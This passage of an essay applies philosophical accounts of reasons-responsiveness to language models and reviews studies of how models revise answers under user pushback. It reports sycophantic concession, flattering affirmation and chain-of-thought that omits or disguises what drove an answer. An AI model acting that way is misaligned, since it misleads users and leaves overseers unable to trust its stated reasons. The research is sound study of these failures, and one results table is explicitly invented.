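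They also tested whether the better advocates won through better content or better presentation. They set each of two advocates against a copy of itself and gave the copy a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight combinations of advocate and judge, with win rates between 51% and 68%. Only one of the eight results was significant by itself, but it would be unlikely for all eight to favor the summary by chance. So the content of the arguments seems to have had a modest influence.

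The number of arguments had no consistent effect. The four Qwen set-ups favoured the advocate who made more separate points, while Gemini favoured the one who made fewer.

Suttle and Lillis also asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side would be more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, when about 90 would be expected by chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the model judges did. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it lowest. The models may have been responding to features that lawyers don't regard as strengths. But the graduates agreed too little to establish which arguments were stronger, and without an agreed order of strength, we can't test whether the models follow it.

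## Turning a recognised reason into a revision (reactivity)

A model could rank every reason on the loan ladder correctly and still tell the man that a month's delay won't do any harm. Matilda, the waltzing dancer, fails in the same way. Fischer and Ravizza are far more lenient about failing to act on a recognised reason than about failing to recognise one. They require only that the agent's mechanism turn a recognised reason into action in at least one possible scenario.

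### Why one scenario is enough

Requiring a reaction every time would excuse the weak-willed shoplifter, but this doesn't explain why Fischer and Ravizza stop at one scenario. They could have asked for a reaction in most scenarios, or in those most like the actual one. They stop at one because they believe that reactivity is "all of a piece". Applied to the shoplifter, their argument goes roughly as follows:

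1. In at least one possible scenario, the mechanism that led him to steal leads him to hold back, because he recognises a sufficient reason to. A policeman is standing beside him, for example.
2. A mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason can react to any other.
3. So the mechanism that led him to steal could have reacted to the reason he actually had, which was that stealing is wrong.
4. The control that responsibility requires is a general capacity of the mechanism, and an agent can have a capacity without using it.
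5. So he had this control when he stole.

If the second premise is true, further scenarios add nothing, because the first one shows what the mechanism can do. The premise has some appeal because acting on a judgment seems to take the same self-control whatever the judgment is about, whereas the ability to recognise a reason varies with the subject. A person may, for example, understand money well and grief badly.

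But self-control also seems to come in degrees, and some reasons make it easier to exercise than others. A cyclist who can climb a hill with a strong tailwind may not be able to climb it in still air. Similarly, the fear of arrest might help the shoplifter resist a temptation that he could not resist on moral grounds alone. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, admits that the claim is "not entirely uncontentious" and adds that an agent who can react to any reason may still find it very difficult to do so in a particular situation.

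### Fred and the fire

The philosopher Alfred Mele pressed this point with the case of Fred, whose fear of open spaces has kept him indoors for ten years. His family have tried persuasion and offered him many incentives, but he stays at home even when his daughter marries. Fred is more afraid of fire, however, and if his house had been on fire that day, he would have left it and gone to the wedding. Because he would have gone in that one scenario, he is weakly reactive. Mele doubts that Fred is responsible for missing the wedding, because Fred isn't responsible for his phobia and only something as frightening as a fire could move him.

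Fischer and Ravizza reply that Fred is responsible but need not be blameworthy. On their view, being responsible means being a suitable target for attitudes such as resentment and respect, whether or not anyone ought to feel them. People can be responsible even for morally neutral acts. Fischer and Ravizza would not blame Fred, but they want to distinguish him from somebody with a literally irresistible urge and from somebody whose brain a scientist is manipulating. They apply the "all of a piece" claim to him, arguing that since his mechanism can react to a fire, it can react to his daughter's wedding.

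Fred really does differ from the marionette, but the reply implies that almost nobody is like the marionette. Mele argued that we can usually imagine an incentive drastic enough to move even an extreme addict or phobic. If so, hardly any ordinary compulsion is irresistible, and nearly all of these people will count as responsible under the theory. Excusing them would then require a theory of blame, which Fischer and Ravizza have not yet worked out.

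The fire is also an odd test of whether Fred can act on his judgment, since he leaves the burning house because he fears the fire more than he fears leaving. Mele stipulates that the right sort of causal sequence leads him out, so Fred does act for a reason. But this hardly shows that he could overcome his phobia when the reason for leaving arouses no fear.

McKenna criticises the reactivity condition on similar grounds and suggests strengthening it enough to exclude such cases, while keeping it weaker than the receptivity condition. He concedes, crediting Mele, that saying how much weaker is "a tall order". In his view, Fischer and Ravizza can't leave this vague, because they aim to give necessary and sufficient conditions for guidance control.

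By 2006 Fischer was willing to accept a change of this kind. He imagines "spheres of responsiveness" around the actual situation, and reactions in the outermost spheres would no longer be enough. The fire would presumably lie in an outer sphere and a kind word from Fred's daughter in an inner one. Fischer doesn't say where to draw the line between them, and he thinks the main parts of his theory would survive wherever others drew it.

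### What one revision proves about a model

For a model that samples its replies, the one-scenario standard is close to empty. The function that turns a model's calculations into probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. Unless the software discards unlikely tokens before it draws one, as many products do, every possible reply has some chance of appearing, including one that withdraws the advice. Suppose a model reverses itself in 1% of replays whatever the user writes. The chance of seeing at least one reversal is then

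1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

in 100 replays, and about 95% in 300. An experimenter who kept going would almost certainly find the one scenario. Only the requirement that the agent act *for* the recognised reason excludes these reversals, and a single transcript can't show whether a model meets it.

Suppose we knew that a model had once corrected a sum because a user pointed out the mistake. If a model that can react to one reason can react to any, this model could also withdraw its advice about the loan because the brother had forgiven the debt. That is a lot to conclude from one corrected sum, and there is some reason to doubt it. Laubrock's probes suggested that post-training can bring a model's answers into line with its internal information on one task but not on another, so a model may also be able to act on a recognised reason when answering about one subject but not another.

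An experimenter could test the claim that reactivity is "all of a piece" by collecting several types of objection that a model recognises as sound, then comparing its revision rate for each type with its rate when the user just asks again. If the model revised in response to objections about arithmetic but never to objections about promises, the claim would seem false of that model. Fischer could answer that the model can react to objections about promises, but only with great difficulty. The claim would then no longer predict what the model will do, and a capacity the model never exercises would be of little use to a user with a good objection about a promise.

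### Responding often enough

The philosopher Nicole Vincent has proposed replacing the test. She calls Fischer's account *synchronic* because it depends on how the mechanism, as it is at one moment, would behave in other possible worlds. She agrees that this captures one ordinary sense of "capacity", but objects that it is the wrong sense for justifying blame, let alone retributive punishment. The fact that someone's mechanism would have produced the right action in some other world seems a poor ground for resenting what they did in this one. Her own *diachronic* account depends on whether the mechanism responds to reasons sufficiently often in the actual world, over a span of time. She intends it to replace only the test and leave the rest of Fischer's theory in place.

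Fred fails this test because in ten years none of his family's efforts got him out of the house, and we don't need to ask whether he would leave in a fire. The weak-willed shoplifter's case depends on his record. If he usually pays for what he takes, his mechanism responds often enough, and he is to blame for the occasion when it didn't. If he has stolen at every opportunity since he was twelve, he may not be to blame on Vincent's account, which many people will find backwards. She has to say that such a record can be evidence of incapacity rather than wickedness, though we can't always tell which from the record alone.

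Her standard suits language models better than Fischer's because it is a rate, which experiments can measure. Suppose two models each recognise 1,000 user objections as sound, and one acts on 940 of them while the other acts on three. Both are weakly reactive, provided each made at least one revision for the reason given, but only the first could plausibly meet Vincent's condition.

But her account needs a threshold, which is no easier to set than the border of Fischer's spheres. She has no firm view about the time span either. The span matters for a person because character changes and one good week is little evidence. A model's weights stay the same until the developer replaces them, so a thousand conversations in one afternoon may be as informative as a thousand spread over a year, as long as they cover the same range of objections. Once the developer replaces the weights, the old record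 may no longer apply.

Replayed conversations fall somewhere between the two accounts. Each replay really happens, but the experimenter chose the objection, so a set of replays measures what the model does in scenarios that might never have come up. Replays therefore address Fischer's question, and they also measure how often the model reacts to the objection. Answering Vincent's question requires the objections that people actually raise, in the proportions in which they raise them. A model that reacts well to an experimenter's neatly written arguments could still react poorly when users express good points badly.

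### Rare errors

Raising the threshold will not solve every problem, because an agent can react almost perfectly and still fail in ways that seem to be nobody's fault. In *The Fallibility Paradox*, Sripada (2019) imagines Fei, who is deeply committed to doing her best on 1,000 trials of the Stroop task. In this psychological test, the names of colours appear in ink of a different colour, and the participant has to respond to either the word or the ink colour and ignore the other. Fei gets 996 trials right and four wrong.

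By any reasonable standard, Fei's mechanism responded to reasons on every trial, including the four she got wrong. On a theory that bases responsibility on responsiveness, she therefore seems responsible for them. Yet she could not avoid making a few errors. People usually get 5 to 10% of such trials wrong, and although rewards reduce the errors, virtually nobody eliminates them over a long session. If Fei has a 99.6% chance of success on each trial, her chance of completing all 1,000 without an error is 0.996^1000, or about 1.8%.

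Vincent's account has the same difficulty, since Fei responds to reasons more often than it requires. Sripada favours a different kind of theory, on which people are responsible for actions that express what they value. Fei's errors conflict with everything she wants, so on this view she isn't responsible for them.

A model that acted on 99.6% of the objections it recognised as sound would still fail 4,000 times in a million conversations. The distribution of those failures would matter too, and the overall rate would not show it. If the failures were scattered evenly over subjects and users, they would resemble Fei's slips. If nearly all of them occurred when the model had given its advice confidently, they would point to a specific weakness that a developer could reasonably try to train away.

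### When verdict and revision come apart

A model may recognise that a criticism gives it a reason to revise its advice but leave the advice unchanged, or it may reject the criticism and revise anyway. Suppose the woman with the unpaid loan objects that her brother called the money a gift. A model might write that a gift would cancel the debt, but then repeat that she should speak up. If she only writes, "Families don't work like that," another model might write that this is no reason to keep quiet, but then advise her to keep quiet.

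The first model is like Matilda. It judges the criticism sound but keeps its answer. The second judges the criticism unsound but concedes anyway, as someone might sign a petition just so the canvasser will leave. The clauses of weak reactivity don't cover the second case, but it is a failure of the same capacity, since in both cases the model's judgment doesn't determine what it does.

Neither failure is easy to identify from outside. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that models resist incorporating feedback on their solutions, and rules out the model's confidence, its familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as explanations. Changing how replies were sampled helped only modestly. This looks like the Matilda failure, but the paper suggests that problems in understanding feedback, following instructions and updating beliefs may all contribute. A model that misunderstood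 the feedback never recognised the reason, so its failure would be one of receptivity.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports a failure close to the petition signer's. Models push back less on a false claim when a user asserts it while asking for information than when the user asks them to verify it, although their answers when asked to verify it show that they can identify the claim as false. The gap was smaller for Qwen 3.5 models than for others. Since the user asserts the claim at the start, the models are letting a false claim pass rather than abandoning an earlier answer.

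In the same experiments, when models did correct a user, they often mixed the correction with affirmation, so the user may not notice it. This makes concessions harder to count. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of 32,340 replies by 14 models to users who disagreed with them, separates what happens to the claim from how the model positions its own authority. A reply that thanks the woman for her insight into families and still tells her to speak up therefore counts as keeping the answer. The study collected each reply only once, so it can't show how often a model would have responded differently to the same objection.

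### The same argument as judge and as respondent

An experimenter can measure a model's verdict separately by showing it two arguments side by side and asking which is better. The experimenter then starts a conversation from the model's original answer and presents the opposing argument as the user's rebuttal. If the model prefers its own argument in the comparison but gives it up in the conversation, something other than its assessment of the arguments apparently changed its answer.

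In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) ran this comparison on eight models. They took 300 multiple-choice questions from each of five collections, covering everyday knowledge, logic, medicine and academic subjects, and had the models reason step by step to an answer. Where two models disagreed, they used the second model's reasoning to challenge the first. These rebuttals are more natural than arguments written on request to defend a wrong answer, because some model had reasoned that way on its own. For most models, the original answer was right in about half of the disagreements, and whenever it was wrong, the challenger was right.

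In the conversation, the user asked the model to assess the challenger's full reasoning, consider it alongside its earlier analysis, and choose a final answer. In the comparison, the model saw the question and both answers in one prompt and chose the answer it judged more accurate. The table gives the percentage of disagreements in which each model chose the challenger's answer, first as a judge and then after the rebuttal.

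| Model | Original answer right: judge / rebuttal | Original answer wrong: judge / rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.3 / 27.5 | 41.1 / 45.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 / 23.5 | 39.7 / 49.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 16.3 / 20.8 | 39.7 / 48.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 56.1 / 66.5 | 73.6 / 80.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.7 / 26.8 | 54.5 / 46.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.4 / 80.3 | 69.7 / 91.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25.7 / 49.6 | 55.6 / 80.6 |
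| Llama 4 Scout | 35.5 / 66.7 | 71.3 / 89.1 |

Seven of the eight models favoured the challenger more when its argument came from a user in conversation than when they acted as judges. The differences were large for the Llama models but small for DeepSeek-V3, where they could be due to chance. GPT-4o mini favoured the challenger less in conversation than as a judge.

The user's rebuttal made most models more willing to concede whether or not the challenger was right, but had little effect on how well they told right challengers from wrong ones. Converting each model's figures into sensitivity gives an average d' of 0.68 for models acting as judges and 0.64 after a rebuttal. For Llama 3.3 70B, d' fell from 0.68 to 0.53, while its bias towards conceding grew, with c falling from −0.17 to −1.12. Kim and Khashabi use a simpler measure of the benefit, subtracting the rate at which models concede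 right answers from the rate at which they concede wrong ones. The difference is 24.6 points for the judges and 21.1 after a full rebuttal. They advise users who want to correct a model to open a new session and present the disagreement as a comparison.

However, they compared the overall rates, not the model's two responses to each argument. Suppose two models each judge 50 of 100 rebuttals sound and each concede to 50. The first concedes to 48 of the rebuttals it judged sound and to two of the others. The second concedes to 25 of each, so its verdict has no bearing on whether it concedes. Comparing overall rates would show no gap between judging and conceding for either model.

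Still, the overall rates set limits on how often the two failures occurred. Llama 4 Scout chose the challenger in 53.4% of all disagreements as a judge and conceded in 77.9% after a rebuttal. It therefore conceded to arguments it had not preferred in between 24.5% and 46.6% of disagreements. For DeepSeek-V3 the range is 4.8% to 36.5%, so there could be many mismatches despite its small overall difference. GPT-4o mini chose the challenger in 46.1% of disagreements as a judge and in 37.6% after a rebuttal, so in at least 8.5% it kept an answer that it had ranked second, which is the Matilda failure.

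### What the models reacted to

Kim and Khashabi also varied how much reasoning the rebuttal contained. On average, models conceded to 56.1% of full rebuttals, 43.3% of those with half the sentences removed, and 24.1% of those that gave only an answer. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the quality of both arguments in 319 of the disagreements on a 25-point scale. On average, the rebuttal scored 0.89 points higher than the original argument when the model conceded and 2.58 points lower when it did not.

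The models were apparently reacting in part to the quality of the reasoning. But the difference of about 3.5 points is only half a standard deviation, so the two distributions overlapped a lot. Right answers also probably came with better arguments, and a model that was simply less sure of its wrong answers would show some of the same pattern.

But a user who wrote just "The answer should be C" won 84.5% of the time, well above the rate for a page of reasoning. The answer-only rebuttal, which asked the model to assess "Answer: C", contained the same information but won 24.1% of the time. GPT-4o mini conceded to the formal version 4.2% of the time and to the blunt one 71.0% of the time. Part of this gap may arise because the formal version tells the model to assess an answer and make up its mind, whereas a model might read the blunt one as an instruction to print C. In that case, the model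 could print C without changing its judgment, and a user who had only meant to disagree would not be able to tell.

The conversation might change the model's assessment, so the side-by-side choice may not show what the model thinks when it concedes. Kim and Khashabi noticed that their models seldom apologised when they gave way, and that the models distorted or dropped their original reasoning to fit the user's. A model that does this may never represent the rebuttal as unsound during the conversation. Its mistake would then be in recognising reasons, and its revision would be consistent with its mistaken assessment. Similarly, a juror who gives in to the others often comes to believe in the verdict.

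The two conditions also differ in that the rebuttal was the last argument the model read, which may have given it more influence. A user's disagreement can also be evidence, as the smoke-alarm example showed, though the judge also knew that somebody had given the other answer. Suttle and Lillis's one-sided test controlled for some of these differences. In that test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same contrast but Gemini 3.1 Pro showed very little, so the contrast is not a fixed feature of language models. An experimenter could measure the model's verdict more directly by asking for it during the conversation, before the final answer, but writing the verdict down would probably influence that answer.

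### When the model can see its own answer

In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, the model could see its original answer in both conditions. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested the effect of hiding it. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told them that another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had given the same answer, the opposite one, or an answer that was not shown. The adviser was fictitious and gave no argument. The model saw its own first answer in half of the conditions and "xx" in its place in the other half. Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, which answered 2,000 questions in each of 36 conditions.

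When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer in 85.0% of cases if its first answer was hidden and in 39.2% if it was visible, although the evidence was the same. It never changed its answer when that answer was visible and it had no usable advice.

Since the prompt stated the adviser's accuracy, Kumaran and colleagues could also calculate how far the advice should have moved the model. If the model's confidence in its first answer is p and an adviser with accuracy a disagrees, the new confidence should be

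p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

With p at 0.9 and a at 0.7, this gives 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79, so the model should keep its answer. In general, it should switch only when p is lower than a. When its answer was hidden, Gemma switched at far higher confidence.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | An ideal reasoner switches below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% confidence | 77% confidence |
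| 60% | 60% confidence | 92% confidence |
| 70% | 70% confidence | 96% confidence |

The first row is the most striking. The prompt explained that 50% accuracy was no better than chance, so the advice gave no reason to revise, but Gemma usually revised anyway unless it was more than 77% sure. Across all accuracy levels, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it about the right amount.

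Gemma took the adviser's accuracy into account, and its threshold rose as the adviser became more reliable. It recognised which advice was stronger, so it would score well on a test that measured only whether it ranked advice correctly. However, it overreacted to all of the advice.

When Gemma could see its first answer, it still gave opposing advice about twice the weight it should have, after allowing for the confidence it gained just from seeing that answer. These two errors had opposite effects, so its final confidence after disagreement was on average only 0.09 too high, compared with 0.30 too low when the answer was hidden. In an ordinary conversation, where a model's own answer is always visible, the model could therefore revise about as much as it should because its extra confidence in that answer happens to offset its oversensitivity to criticism. If a user reduced that extra confidence,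 the model would revise too much.

Kumaran and colleagues also found the tendency to keep visible answers in GPT-4o and o1-preview, and the overweighting of opposing advice in GPT-4o. They could not check for overweighting in o1-preview because its probabilities were unavailable. A DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights did not follow the advice at all. These models are now old. In 2026, Basta and colleagues and Yang and colleagues tested stronger models, which gave up correct answers much less often.

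These figures mostly concern confidence and answers changing together, so they don't isolate cases where a model can identify the right answer but doesn't act on it. A further experiment by Kumaran and colleagues comes closer. They asked the model which of two numbers was even, a question it could answer perfectly, and in one condition replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model then changed the answer in 74.5% of cases, averaged over the types of advice, so it was not merely copying what it saw. In about a quarter of cases, it kept an answer it could easily have recognised as wrong. When the answer it saw was right, it still changed it in 8.8% of cases.

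## Whether the model revises because of the reason

A person can recognise a good reason to do something but do it for a different reason. A man who knows he ought to visit his mother in hospital may go only because he wants to use the car park. His visit doesn't show weak reactivity, which requires one scenario in which the agent "chooses and does otherwise for the reason in question" (Cyr and Tognazzini, *What Time Travel Teaches Us About Moral Responsibility*).

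This clause is hard to apply to models because a user's objection and reason usually come in the same message. Suppose the woman with the unpaid loan writes, "That's wrong. My brother told me last Christmas to treat the money as a gift." The model withdraws its advice and explains that a gift cancels the debt. If it would also have withdrawn the advice after "That's wrong" alone, her brother's remark may have affected only the explanation. A reason can also cause a revision without appearing in the reply. The model might answer only "You're right, let it rest", even though it would have kept its advice if she had left out the remark.

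Whether a reason made the difference depends partly on what would have happened without it. Cyr and Tognazzini argue that such facts are evidence of responsiveness but do not constitute it. They discuss Zoe, who travels back in time and tries to kill her younger self. Young Zoe defends herself, and it is impossible for her to let her older self kill her, because the older Zoe would then never have existed. Yet young Zoe's decision-making may be as responsive to reasons as anyone's, and the same kind of process could lead her to give up her life in a war. Similarly, if a company's filter blocked every reply that withdrew earlier advice, replays would show no revisions, even if the model behind the filter responded well to reasons.

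### A four-way replay test

To separate the reason from the objection, an experimenter can replay the conversation about the loan with four different messages:

1. *Sound reason with objection:* "That's wrong. My brother told me last Christmas to treat the money as a gift."
2. *Objection alone:* "That's wrong."
3. *Reason without objection:* "My brother told me last Christmas to treat the money as a gift."
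4. *Objection with irrelevant reason:* "That's wrong. My brother told me last Christmas to treat myself to a nice gift."

The irrelevant reason has as many words as the sound one and shares most of its vocabulary, but it has no bearing on the debt. Here are invented results for five models, as the number of replays out of 100 in which each withdraws its advice:

| Model | Sound reason + objection | Objection alone | Reason alone | Irrelevant reason + objection | Share due to the reason |
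|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason-led | 90 | 10 | 84 | 12 | 87% |
| Objection-led | 92 | 85 | 20 | 88 | 4% |
| Moved by any justification | 90 | 30 | 35 | 86 | 4% |
| Needs both | 88 | 9 | 14 | 11 | 88% |
| Moved by either | 95 | 85 | 90 | 86 | 9% |

The last column comes from comparing the sound reason with the irrelevant one:

share = (revisions with sound reason − revisions with irrelevant reason) / revisions with sound reason

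The reason-led model revises 90 times when the reason is sound and 12 times when it is irrelevant. So about 78 of the 90 revisions, or 87%, depend on what the brother said. Revisions that come from the model's own indecision should occur equally often with both messages, so subtracting the 12 removes them as well. The calculation assumes that a sound reason never prevents a revision that the objection would otherwise have caused. It also doesn't show which 78 revisions were due to the reason. With 100 replays of each message, a gap of four points could easily be chance.

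Comparing the sound reason only with the bare objection would make the model that revises for any justification look strongly responsive to reasons. Adding the sound reason to the objection raises its revisions from 30 to 90, but adding a brother's advice to buy oneself something nice raises them almost as much.

The model that needs both the gift and the objection rarely revises when the woman mentions the gift without objecting. Perhaps the objection prompts it to work out what the gift implies. If so, it still revises for the reason. But a user who didn't know that a gift cancels a debt would have no cause to object, and would keep getting the wrong advice.

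The subtraction is misleading for the model that revises in response to either the reason or the objection. The reason alone produces 90 revisions, but its calculated share is only 9%, because the objection would have produced most of them anyway. This resembles Frankfurt's example of Jones and Black, except that we know Black never intervened. In the original conversation, the text contained both the reason and the objection, and replays can't show which one produced the revision. An experimenter would have to look inside the model to find out.

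Standard tests of sycophancy rarely vary these factors. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out that every benchmark it reviews fixes the content of the pushback and whether the user names an answer. A fifth message, with a relevant but unsound reason, might also be worth adding. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that models gave more weight to sources with methodological-sounding language but hardly distinguished valid statistics from impossible ones. Written reasoning didn't correct this in any of the four models compared.

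### The model's own account

Asking the model why it changed its answer would be much easier, but its explanation wouldn't reliably show what caused the change. By then the text that the model continues contains the objection, the reason and the new answer, so the model is likely to say "a gift cancels the debt" whatever produced the revision. The models that Basta and colleagues questioned mostly admitted the user's influence, but this doesn't show whether the user's reason influenced them or just the fact that the user objected.

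Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is better evidence because the answer depends on that text, but it can still leave out what influenced the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested this by adding hints to questions and checking whether the models' reasoning acknowledged them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports that, in this study, the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often omitted what had driven their answers, with acknowledgment rates as low as 25%.

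Young extended this work to 12 open-weight models that write long reasoning before a separate, visible answer. The models received 498 questions with misleading hints of six kinds, such as a professor's opinion, a leaked answer key or an earlier answer to stay consistent with. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young searched the reasoning and the visible answer in these cases for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

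| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A user who saw only the answers would usually have found no trace of the hint, but the models differed greatly. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 93.0% of cases, but in none of its 819 answers. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned it in its reasoning but not in its answer in only 19.6% of cases.

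The models mentioned the hint most often when they deferred to a professor, doing so in both places in 58.8% of such cases and in neither in only 2.4%. Yet Young's earlier study of the same data, in which another model judged the reasoning as a whole, found this kind of hint to be the least faithfully reported of the six. A response can mention the professor without admitting that the professor's opinion decided the answer, as in "The professor says B, but let me check." Words such as "source" and "pattern" also appear in ordinary reasoning, so the search could find an acknowledgment where there was none. Some models would presumably have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint, and in those cases there was no influence to report.

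Models can sometimes identify faults in their own reasoning that they didn't point out when writing it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed its solutions in a separate session, it marked a step as clearly illogical in all 13 where people had confirmed such an error. The paper suggests that the strongest models are aware of their errors. But Sonnet also marked steps in 40 solutions without a confirmed error, so its result may partly reflect a tendency to mark steps too readily.

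### Reasoning that bends towards the user

An omitted reason is easier to detect than a false one. Suppose a model correctly reads a clock as 3:20, the user says the answer is 4:20, and the model writes, "Looking more closely, the hour hand is just past the four." This cites the right kind of reason for changing a reading, but the clock is the same as before and the only new information is the user's claim.

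In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) looked for changes of this kind in five models that reason about images. The models had to read a clock, answer a yes-or-no question about a pathology image, solve a maths problem with a figure, or make a judgment about people in a photograph, which tested for stereotypes. The researchers kept the questions that a model answered correctly without pressure, then had a user assert a wrong answer, either with the question or in reply to the model's first answer. Three AI judges compared the reasoning before and after the pressure and decided by majority vote. They agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

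The table shows how often, on average, the models adopted the wrong answer when it came with the question. The last column comes from a later experiment on three of the models.

| What the user wrote | Adopted | Recovered with original reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| "The answer is X" | 57.9% | 39.6% |
| An expert's confirmation | 45.1% | 62.0% |
| Everyone consulted agrees | 39.8% | 63.3% |
| "I believe" | 30.2% | 64.0% |
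| "I am absolutely convinced" | 24.0% | 67.3% |

The barest claim, "The answer is X", was the most effective, and it remained so on average when Islam and colleagues tried three other wordings of each message. Models that weighed reasons should have found expertise and agreement more persuasive than a claim with no support. The bare claim was also the most effective on average when it came as a reply, which counts against the possible explanation that it looks like part of the task rather than somebody's opinion when placed directly after a question.

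Each model reasoned correctly and then gave the user's answer anyway in at most 0.5% of its responses. When the models conceded, their reasoning had nearly always moved towards the user's answer first, though the judges saw the reasoning and answer together, which may have made the two labels agree more often. On the clock questions, between 86% and 100% of the concessions began in the model's description of the image. On the stereotype questions, most began with the model acknowledging the user's belief and treating it as a reason to reconsider. Readers can see what happened when the model acknowledges the user's belief, but a new description of the clock hides it. These figures on where the shift began are tentative, because human annotators agreed only moderately about it and no model had read more than 17 clocks correctly to begin with.

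The pathology questions produced the most concessions. When the user's claim came as a reply, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses with reasoning bent towards the user rose from 76.4% to 95.7%. This rise is less alarming because the models had answered only 79 to 99 of the 150 yes-or-no questions correctly, not far above the 75 expected from guessing. A model that unsure of its ground has good reason to give weight to someone else's answer, although it should say that it is doing so.

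Islam and colleagues then tested whether the altered reasoning produced the wrong answers. They took questions on which a model had conceded to all five messages and replaced its reasoning with what it had written before the pressure. They left the user's claim in place and let the model give only a final answer. The model returned to the correct answer in 79.2% of 144 cases on the maths problems, but in only 31.4% of 102 cases on the pathology images.

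So the reasoning text does affect the answer, at least when the answer takes several steps to derive. But the original reasoning presumably also stated the correct conclusion, and a model could have copied it without following the argument. The experiment shows that the user's claim can affect the answer through the written reasoning. It does not show why the reasoning changed, which is what the clause about acting for a reason concerns.

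### Persuasion and stable moral reasoning

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* contains a small test that seems to bear on whether a model with a settled way of reasoning about morality yields to good arguments and resists pressure, as one might hope. The models reasoned about moral scenarios in four steps, and another model scored how far each step drew on each of five ethical theories, such as Kant's theory of duty or utilitarianism. The resulting sequence is called a *trajectory*. It is consistent if the same theory dominates every step, and it drifts if the dominant theory changes.

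The researchers chose 20 consistent and 20 drifting trajectories from Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They tried three kinds of persuasion on each and counted a modified or reversed judgment as a flip.

| Persuasion | Drifting | Consistent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist reframing | 80% | 40% | 2.00 |
| Emotional manipulation | 85% | 70% | 1.21 |
| Appeal to authority | 100% | 95% | 1.05 |

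Each ratio is the flip rate for drifting trajectories divided by the rate for consistent ones. It measures how well stability predicts resistance to one kind of persuasion, not how effective that persuasion is. Appeals to authority changed the most judgments but have the lowest ratio. Their ratio couldn't have exceeded 1.05, because consistent trajectories already flipped 95% of the time and the rate for drifting ones can't exceed 100%. The figures therefore can't show that stability matters less against authority than against arguments about consequences.

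The results in the consistent column are more worrying. These trajectories flipped more than twice as often for appeals to authority as for claims about consequences, even though a claim about consequences can be a moral reason and an authority's verdict is usually indirect evidence at best. Some of the resistance to the reframings may have been justified, since they were meant as attacks and may have been poor arguments. The study also had no version with an irrelevant perspective. A model that reports a modified judgment whenever somebody offers an "additional perspective" could produce the 95% rate whether or not that perspective cites an authority.

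The counts are also small, with 16 flips against 8 for consequentialist reframing. Across all three kinds of persuasion the ratio was 1.29 (p = 0.015), but that test treats 120 results from only 40 trajectories as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

### Evidence from inside the network

Researchers can also trace a user's influence through a model's internal calculations. Much of this work concerns *attention heads*, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. In a method called patching, researchers run a model with and without the user's opinion, then copy one head's output from the run without the opinion into the run with it, leaving the message unchanged. If the original answer returns, that head helped change the answer.

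Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, used patching on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the user's opinion began to influence the final position in the text at around layer 12, but the model's answer became fixed only from layer 17. A few attention heads in the earlier layers carried the opinion. Switching them off removed most of the concessions and barely affected accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion. In the other two models, the opinion was spread over more heads.

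Mostly the same heads were influential when the user objected in a second message, and when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. But when the user wrote only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", only four of the ten most influential heads were the same. Several of the others carried the model's original, correct answer and seemed to suppress it. So the model can make the same concession through partly different mechanisms, depending on whether the challenge suggests an answer.

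None of those messages contained an argument. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) used arguments, as well as appeals to credibility and emotion, to support false answers. In four families of models, a few attention heads in the middle layers largely determined which option the model chose. These heads copied whichever option they attended to, and persuasive passages redirected their attention. Sun and colleagues traced this redirection to heads in earlier layers that responded mainly to keywords in the passage.

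A model that responds mainly to keywords might hardly distinguish "treat the money as a gift" from "treat myself to a nice gift". The result doesn't show that the model works this way, because a head that copies an answer may depend on some weighing of evidence earlier in the network. Sun and colleagues also studied only cases in which a passage had led the model to a false answer, so their results don't show what happens when the argument is sound.

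Other evidence suggests that models register a user's error while agreeing with it. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, found attention heads in twelve open-weight models that carry a signal that a statement is wrong, both when the model is assessing the statement and when it is agreeing with a user who made it. Silencing these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy stayed about the same. The signal therefore normally helps restrain agreement, but doesn't always prevent it. When the model agrees despite the signal, its concession looks like the petition signer's, though, as with Laubrock's probes, the signal may not amount to a judgment.

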